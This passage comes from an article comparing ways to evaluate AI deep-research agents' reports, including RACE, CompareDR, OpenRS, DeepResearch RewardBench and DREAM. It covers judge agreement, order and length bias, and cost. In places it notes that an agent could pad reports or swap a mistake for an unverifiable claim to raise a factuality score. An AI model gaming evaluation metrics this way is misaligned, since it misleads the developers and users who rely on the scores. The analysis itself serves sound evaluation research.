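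By then, GPT-5.5 had replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but the references were still the Gemini reports from April 2025. The change of judge raised the scores of the four original agents by about one point each and didn't change their order. This suggests that large differences between agents don't depend on the choice of judge, but many published comparisons rely on smaller differences.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's agent scores 48.88 overall in the original paper, 49.71 in the papers on AgentDisCo and FS-Researcher, and 49.98 on the current leaderboard. OpenAI's agent scores 46.98, 46.45 and 47.84 in the same sources, so Gemini's lead varies between 1.9 and 3.3 points. LongCat's lead over ChatGPT is 0.3 points. Meituan's researchers note that their results do not establish statistical significance and that not every agent had a score for every question. To claim a small improvement, a developer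 needs to grade both agents with the same judge on the same questions, preferably more than once.

Some of the researchers behind DeepResearch Bench have since built *DeepResearch Bench II* (2026), which does not put reference reports in the prompt. It has 132 questions and 9,430 pass-or-fail rubric items, which are taken from expert-written articles and which experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing. A score of 50 means that a report met half the items, whereas on the first benchmark it means that the report equalled an old report from Google. The strongest agents tested in the 2026 paper met fewer than half the items, and LongCat later scored 51.35.

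The measured improvement in Google's and OpenAI's agents differs between the two benchmarks. The table compares earlier versions on the official leaderboards with the versions Meituan tested in 2026, which used Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 was the judge throughout.

| Agent | RACE, earlier version | RACE, 2026 version | DeepResearch Bench II, earlier version | DeepResearch Bench II, 2026 version |
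|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 49.98 | 50.21 | 39.98 | 46.72 |
| OpenAI | 47.84 | 54.95 | 43.00 | 47.16 |

Google's agent gained 6.7 points on DeepResearch Bench II but only 0.2 on RACE, while OpenAI's gained 4.2 on DeepResearch Bench II and 7.1 on RACE. Google's newer reports may include more of the facts that experts want without being better overall. The references could also explain some of the difference, since RACE compares Google's new reports with its old ones. But the benchmarks use different questions and criteria, and the earlier versions of the agents may not be identical on both leaderboards. Grading the same reports with RACE against references from another company would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of reference.

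## Comparing two reports directly

A pairwise comparison needs no reference, whereas a RACE score depends partly on the reference the evaluator chose. It could also help evaluators notice padding, because a report's wordiness is easier to see beside a concise report with the same content.

### How CompareDR works

*CompareDR* combines pairwise comparison with a checklist. Its 40 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, come from DeepResearch Bench, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. Nine research agents each answered every question, producing 360 reports.

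The researchers finalized 1,099 criteria before grading any reports. Language models generated candidates, mostly from the original benchmarks' rubrics, and three reviewers voted to keep, revise or remove each one. Of the final criteria, 776 are pointwise items and 323 are pairwise guidelines, which specify what the judge should compare between two reports.

| Dimension | Pointwise items | Pairwise guidelines |
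|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (covering what the question asks for) | 669 | 0 |
| Evidence | 106 | 38 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 98 |
| Synthesis | 0 | 67 |
| Readability | 1 | 120 |

Responsiveness is the dimension closest to a coverage score, and all its criteria are pointwise. A judge can read a single report and check whether it states the assumptions behind an estimate. It is harder to judge how useful an analysis is without another to compare it with. For a question about elderly consumers in Japan up to 2050, one report modelled total demand under different assumptions, while another described groups of consumers and what each might buy. Both could meet every item on a checklist and still differ in how much they help the reader.

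The main judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, first makes a map of each report's claims, linking each claim to the paragraph or table row it came from and recording which claims support, qualify or rebut others. For each guideline about content, the judge picks the relevant claims from both maps, retrieves the original passages and lists up to three differences. It then decides which report is better on that guideline and whether the advantage is slight or clear. It compares the full texts for readability, since the maps would hide padding and clumsy wording.

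If a doubtful claim could change the decision, the judge can request a fact check. A second model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reads the pages cited for the claim and searches the web if they don't confirm or refute it. In one comparison of reports on removing alcohol from wine, Gemini's report described a spinning cone column but cited a study of a different device. After the fact check, the other report's advantage on the relevant guideline went from slight to clear.

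The judge compares each pair twice, with the reports in opposite orders. An extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which allows for ties and for slight or clear preferences, then turns the results into scores from 0 to 100. Pointwise marks are converted to the same scale, so a 3 out of 5 becomes 50. Responsiveness and evidence each make up 30% of the total, and readability makes up 20%. The last 20% is the average of reasoning and synthesis. For OpenAI's agent, which ranked first, the calculation is

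$$0.3 \times 93.07 + 0.3 \times 86.09 + 0.2 \times \frac{74.83 + 73.74}{2} + 0.2 \times 72.35 \approx 83.08$$

### Writing criteria after reading both reports

An evaluator can also let the judge write the criteria after it has seen both texts. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this, called OpenRS. The judge lists the differences between two answers and writes a set of weighted criteria for that pair. It follows general instructions, called a meta-rubric, that set out which principles to apply and which faults to treat as most serious. A program separately checks requirements that don't need a comparison, such as a word limit.

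For each criterion $k$, the judge gives a verdict $v_k$ from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (the first answer is much better). The overall preference is the average verdict, weighted by $w_k$:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose the judge compares the concise heat pump answer with the padded one. The concise answer is more accurate (weight 5, verdict 1) and explains its advice much better (weight 3, verdict 2), but the padded answer covers slightly more (weight 2, verdict −1). The preference is (5 + 6 − 2)/10, or 0.9 in favour of the concise answer, although both answers would get the same coverage score.

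OpenRS saves people from writing a rubric for every question. But criteria based on the differences between two answers can't catch something both leave out. If neither heat pump answer mentioned insulation, the comparison wouldn't reveal the omission. The judge could also form an overall impression first and then write criteria to justify it, which is harder when someone else has fixed the criteria in advance.

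Jia and colleagues developed OpenRS for training chat models and tested it on general benchmarks of human preferences. CompareDR tests it, among other methods, on research reports.

### Agreement with one reader

CompareDR uses 80 pairs of reports, two for each question, from seven agents. A reviewer read each pair without knowing which agents had written the reports and chose the better report or declared a tie. The table lists how often each method agreed with the reviewer. In "direct comparison", GPT-5.5 read both full reports and chose between them without the maps, guidelines or fact checks.

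| Method | Matches out of 80 | Agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hybrid method | 69 | 86.25% | 77.50–93.75% |
| Direct comparison | 67 | 83.75% | 76.25–91.25% |
| Pairwise guidelines only | 66 | 82.50% | not given |
| OpenRS | 63 | 78.75% | 68.75–87.50% |
| Pointwise items only | 62 | 77.50% | not given |
| Source benchmarks' own scores | 51 | 63.75% | 52.50–73.75% |

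The hybrid method matched only two more pairs than direct comparison. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.75 to 8.75 percentage points, so the study doesn't show that the extra steps help the judge pick the better report. Withholding the fact-check results from the scoring didn't change the number of matches.

The source benchmarks did much worse than CompareDR, but pairwise comparison explains only part of the gap. CompareDR's pointwise items, which score each report separately, matched 11 more pairs than the source benchmarks' scores did. Reviewers had revised the wording of these items, and a newer judge scored them than some of the source benchmarks used. Adding the pairwise guidelines raised the total by another seven pairs.

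The reviewer called seven pairs ties, but the hybrid method picked a winner in all of them. In the other 73 pairs, it picked the same winner as the reviewer 69 times (95%). The method is therefore good at finding the better report when there is one, but there is no evidence that it can identify ties. An evaluator needs both abilities to determine whether a longer report is any better than a shorter one.

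The hybrid method also agreed with the reviewer less often on individual dimensions than overall: 79% of the time on reasoning, 73% on synthesis, 68% on readability, 65% on responsiveness and 59% on evidence. Its choice of the better report is therefore more trustworthy than its explanation of where that report is stronger, even though explaining the differences is one of the benchmark's main purposes.

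All these figures appear to depend on one person's judgement. According to the paper's appendix, "a separate reviewer" judged the 80 pairs, and the annotators were members of the project team. Another reader might have preferred different reports. The reviewer also worked from definitions of the same five dimensions that the method scores, which could have raised agreement between the two. The researchers deliberately included pairs with large score gaps, which are easier to judge, so the 86% can't be compared with the 66% that Lv and colleagues' rubric generator achieved on pairs of reports that were similar in quality.

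Several of the researchers work for Meituan, which makes the LongCat research agent, and the first four people named on the CompareDR paper also co-wrote LongCat's technical report. LongCat ranks second of the nine agents, with 82.62 points. In the seven-agent set that the reviewer's pairs came from, it scored 68.77, and its readability score was 32.99, compared with 66.61 in the nine-agent set.

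The two sets seem to contain different LongCat reports. Five of the other six agents have the same responsiveness score in both, so their reports probably didn't change, but LongCat's score rose from 89.94 to 93.59. The newer reports, which put LongCat in second place, may well be better, but the comparison with human preferences doesn't cover them.

### Editing reports in a known direction

A judge can agree with a reader for the wrong reasons, for example by choosing longer reports that happen to be better. Deliberately changing a report's quality, or editing it while keeping the quality the same, tests more directly what a score responds to. CompareDR took one report for each of the 40 questions and planned three revisions of it, one better, one worse and one of equal quality. Three reviewers assessed the plans, and an AI system, Codex Astra, rewrote the reports.

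The revisions mostly kept the facts and topics and changed the analysis, caveats, synthesis and presentation, so a plain coverage score should barely change. Reviewers compared the revisions with the originals and confirmed the intended direction for all 120. Since readers often disagree about reports, a perfect result suggests that the changes were obvious or that the reviewers knew what to look for.

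The next table shows how many revisions each method classified correctly. It leaves out one equivalent revision because the source benchmark's score for it was missing.

| Method | Improved | Worsened | Equivalent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full hybrid method | 32 of 40 (80%) | 19 of 40 (48%) | 26 of 39 (67%) | 65% |
| Same criteria, all pointwise | 6 of 40 (15%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 29 of 39 (74%) | 41% |
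| RACE | 12 of 40 (30%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 17 of 39 (44%) | 41% |
| Source benchmarks' own scores | 21 of 40 (53%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 6 of 39 (15%) | 36% |

For the pointwise version, the researchers turned every pairwise guideline into an item scored from 1 to 5. The pointwise version and the hybrid method both used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge, so the difference between them is good evidence that comparing reports helps. The other two methods used different judges.

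The gap of 80% to 15% on improved reports exaggerates the difference, though. Each method counts a change as real only if the score moves by more than a threshold, which is 1.70 points for the hybrid method and 3.34 for the pointwise method. If a report goes from 80.0 to 82.5, the hybrid method classifies it as improved and the pointwise method classifies it as equivalent. A higher threshold correctly identifies more of the equivalent revisions but fewer of the improved ones. The source benchmarks had a threshold of only 0.10, so they tended to miss equivalent revisions instead. Overall accuracy, 65% compared with 41%, is a fairer summary.

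The researchers chose each threshold to give the best results on these same revisions. All four methods had this advantage, so it doesn't obviously favour the hybrid one, but every method would probably do somewhat worse on new reports.

The hybrid method missed more than half of the worsened reports and did no better on them than RACE. Codex Astra may have polished the prose even when it was meant to weaken the report, which could have hidden some of the damage from the judge. Whatever the reason, a developer using the method to check a new version of an agent would be more likely to notice an improvement than a decline.

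The researchers also tested whether the score for the edited dimension moved in the right direction.

| Edited dimension | Hybrid method | Same criteria, all pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 21 of 25 (84%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Reasoning | 32 of 56 (57%) | 27 of 56 (48%) |
| Evidence | 8 of 18 (44%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Synthesis | 8 of 22 (36%) | 7 of 22 (32%) |
| Responsiveness | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

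Readability accounts for 15 of the hybrid method's 20 extra correct answers. With readability excluded, the hybrid method was right 50% of the time and the pointwise method 45%. Comparing reports directly seems to help most with differences in presentation, which is where a coverage score is weakest.

None of the revisions isolated the effect of padding, and CompareDR was checked for bias from report order and the choice of judge, but not from length. Its readability guidelines include how efficiently a person can read each report, so a padded report should lose points, but it is unknown how many.

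### Pairs of similar length

Liu and colleagues reduced the influence of length by choosing reports that were already about equally long. For DeepResearch RewardBench, they collected reports from 19 families of agents and language models, then grouped reports on the same question whose lengths, excluding web addresses, were within 10% of one another. The benchmark has 160 pairs, 138 groups of three and 33 groups of four.

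The correct answers come from existing RACE scores for DeepResearch Bench questions and existing coverage scores for ResearcherBench questions. To avoid easy cases, Liu and colleagues excluded groups with a gap of more than 10 points on RACE or 30 on coverage.

They then tested whether language models could find the higher-scoring report without seeing the rubric. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 80.0% of pairs when it read both reports together, but on only 50.6% when it scored each one separately. Across the models they tested both ways, comparing reports was more accurate than scoring them separately, by an average of 24.8 percentage points for pairs and 28.4 for groups of four.

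When models scored reports separately, they often gave the same few numbers, especially 80 and 85. Liu and colleagues count ties as wrong answers, which explains part of the gap. Suppose a judge gives equal scores to 35% of pairs and judges 80% of the rest correctly. Its accuracy is 52%, but breaking the ties at random would raise that to about 70%. The result still matters in practice because tied scores don't help someone choose between two reports.

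### When the rubric may be wrong

To find out why judges failed, Liu and colleagues examined 52 wrong answers from three models.

| Type of error | Share | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric mismatch | 63.5% | Valued qualities that the rubric didn't ask for |
| Missing knowledge | 7.7% | Treated a true statement as false |
| Poor sourcing overlooked | 7.7% | Accepted missing or invented references |
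| Structure or length bias | 7.7% | Took headings, tables or length for depth |
| Other | 13.5% | Gave no reasoning |

The missing knowledge was sometimes basic. Two reports on Chinese films gave the same correct box office figure, 154.46 *yi* yuan. One *yi* is 100 million, but two judges read it as a billion, called the figure fabricated, and faulted only one of the reports for it. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred a report with precise figures and no references to one with 40 real references, even though its response noted that the citations named in the first might not exist.

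In the example of length bias, DeepSeek V3 preferred a 27-kilobyte report on Streamable HTTP to a 6.2-kilobyte one because the longer report had more diagrams, code and headings. The 10% limit should have excluded this pair, unless web addresses made up most of the longer report.

Rubric mismatch, by far the largest category, isn't necessarily the judge's error. The main example is the nine-item rubric on whether small language models gain more from reinforcement learning or from distillation. The report with the higher coverage score had 21 references but repeatedly cited one model and one blog post, and it gave no experimental results on small models. The other had 32 different references and measured results. All three judges preferred it, and many readers probably would too. The first report scored higher on coverage because the rubric gave more weight to explaining why distillation works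 better.

The benchmark can't show whether rubric scores are right, because its labels start from those scores. Three people who had or were studying for doctorates ranked each group independently, agreeing 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. Liu and colleagues removed groups where people completely disagreed with the automatic scores, so if a rubric scored the worse report clearly higher, the pair was left out of the benchmark instead of counting against the rubric.

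The filters also removed some of the most informative pairs. On DeepResearch Bench questions, a pair qualified only if at least three of the four RACE dimensions agreed with the overall ranking. This excluded pairs in which one report was better on comprehensiveness and insight and the other on readability and instruction following.

GPT-4.1 had the highest accuracy on pairs, matching 91.9% of the labels, but it may have had an advantage because Liu and colleagues had used it in an early stage of scoring some of the ResearcherBench reports. On groups of three, it found the top report only 60.1% of the time.

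The types of error differed by model. About 80% of the mistakes from missing knowledge came from one Qwen model, and about 80% of those from structure or length came from DeepSeek V3. Using judges from several companies could cancel out some of these errors, but it wouldn't fix rubric mismatch, which was about equally common in all three models.

### What different scores detect

Two other groups deliberately damaged reports to test scores that grade one report at a time. Wang and colleagues tested RubricAtlas's completeness score, which measures how much of an expected financial analysis a report contains. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an evaluator with web search and compared it with RACE and FACT.

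| Damage | Score that fell | Score that hardly changed |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the answer to one part of the question | RubricAtlas completeness for that part, 0.64 to 0.21 | Completeness for unrelated parts, by 0.03 |
| Using information almost a year out of date | DREAM coverage, 79 to 45 | RACE comprehensiveness, 50.02 to 50.04 |
| Adding flawed reasoning | DREAM reasoning quality, by 40% | RACE, by 9% |
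| Replacing true claims with false ones that match their citations | DREAM factuality, in step with the share of false claims | FACT, no change |

The deletions show that a coverage score can locate an omission. Wang and colleagues edited 30 reports and repeated the grading with a second judge, whose completeness score for the affected parts fell from 0.57 to 0.19. Scores for the other parts changed only slightly, about as much as when a judge graded an unchanged report twice.

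The same experiment is less conclusive about padding. Wang and colleagues made reports 40% longer by adding text that was either about a different subject or copied from the report. This changed the total score by 1.1 points out of 100 with one judge and 0.8 with the other, but the margins of error still allow for gains of up to about three points. The experiment also didn't test vague sentences about the right subject, which an agent that pads its work is more likely to write.

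For the test on outdated information, Ben Avraham and colleagues had an agent write three reports on each of 20 fast-changing topics. One report used information from December 2025, one used only pages published before January 2025, and one used only pages published before January 2024. On the question about the current pope, RACE's comprehensiveness score rose from 48 for the report with current information to 56 for the one with the oldest sources, although the sources for both outdated reports predated the election of Leo XIV. DREAM's coverage score fell from 64 to 0.

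DREAM's measure is a coverage score, but an agent searches the web before writing the checklist, so the items contain recent facts. For a question about TikTok's legal status in the United States, one item required the report to give the current deadline of 23 January 2026. RACE required only that the report give the deadline, so a report with an old one could pass. This is a good reason to keep checklists up to date, and a standard coverage score with current items should detect the same problem.

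Ben Avraham and colleagues tested reasoning on only ten questions, adding circular arguments and unsupported claims to reports while keeping the writing fluent. RACE scored several of the flawed reports higher than the sound ones. But DREAM's measure deducts points for logical gaps and unsupported inferences, so the test suited it well.

FACT couldn't have detected the false claims, because it checks only whether a cited page supports a statement. A density measure that counts supported claims in the same way would have the same blind spot. DREAM instead searches for independent evidence on the 30 most important claims in a report. If $S$ of them have full support, $P$ have partial support and $C$ are contradicted, then

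$$\text{factuality} = \frac{S + 0.5P}{S + P + C}$$

DREAM's formula leaves out claims that DREAM can't verify. A report with five supported claims and 25 unverifiable ones would score 1, so an agent could raise its score by replacing a mistake with an unverifiable claim.

Ben Avraham and colleagues asked people to rate DREAM's checklist items and reasoning questions, which scored 0.92 and 0.93 out of 1. They also compared DREAM's writing scores with RACE's readability rankings, but didn't test whether people prefer the reports that DREAM scores higher.

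Judges also find it much easier to agree on whether content is present than on whether an argument is sound. In RubricAtlas, two judges had a kappa of 0.71 on completeness. Their median kappa was only 0.16 on ten general rules about flaws, such as overstated causes and missing steps in an inference. For the rule on whether sources were qualified to support a claim, one judge flagged 341 cases and the other 25, with eight in common. Wang and colleagues therefore kept these rules out of the main score.

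### Order effects

A judge that reads two reports together may favour the one it reads first. Liu and colleagues found that swapping the order of the reports could change a model's accuracy by up to seven percentage points.

In CompareDR, swapping the order of the two reports reversed GPT-5.5's choice in 6.5% of comparisons and changed a win to a tie, or a tie to a win, in another 2.4%. On a smaller set of questions, the reversal rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 13.0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a pilot study, Gemini reversed its choice on readability 20 times, each time choosing the report that came first in both orders.

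Averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders removes a simple preference for whichever report comes first. If the judge chooses the first one shown both times, the result is a tie, which is fair to both agents but doesn't show which report is better.

Changing the judge can also change the ranking. On 20 questions with four agents, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek ranked the agents in the same order, but Gemini put LongCat above both OpenAI and Claude.

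### Preference cycles

Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, were rare in CompareDR. After the researchers averaged the results from the two presentation orders, 34 of 11,305 groups of three reports (0.3%) had a cycle. A judge that chose at random, without ties, would produce cycles in 25% of groups.

Cycles should be least common in these groups because each concerned a single guideline. Combining several criteria can create a cycle even if each criterion gives a clear order.

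| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A | B | C |
| Reasoning | B | C | A |
| Readability | C | A | B |

If report A beats B on two of three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, a judge that picks the report with more wins will produce a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. CompareDR avoids this in its final ranking by scoring each report on every dimension and adding the scores. OpenRS writes new criteria for every pair, so nothing prevents a cycle when an evaluator uses it to compare three or more reports.

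### Cost

CompareDR has nine agents, which gives 36 pairs of reports per question, and the judge compares every pair in both orders. The 323 guidelines therefore needed 23,256 judgments (323 × 36 × 2), while the 776 pointwise items needed 6,984 (776 × 9).

The recorded usage for the whole evaluation, including retries, was 688 million tokens, or about 1.9 million per report. If an average report has 10,000 tokens, a direct comparison that reads all 1,440 pairs in both orders would take about 58 million tokens, a twelfth as many. For someone who only wants to know which report is better, the two extra matches out of 80 are a weak reason to use the full method.

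An evaluator can also compare fewer pairs. When training a model, Jia and colleagues pick one of its answers at random and compare all the others with it, so eight answers need seven comparisons instead of 28. The drawback is similar to RACE's, since every result depends on one answer, and a very weak one would make all the others look good.

CompareDR tested a less drastic way to save tokens when adding a new agent to a ranking of six. Comparing the new agent with two randomly chosen agents on each question, instead of all six, used an estimated 64% fewer tokens and changed its total score by 0.3 points on average. The new agent kept its exact rank in 93% of trials. Most errors were between Claude and LongCat, which were less than half a point apart in that set. An evaluator could therefore start with two opponents and add more comparisons only where the scores are close.
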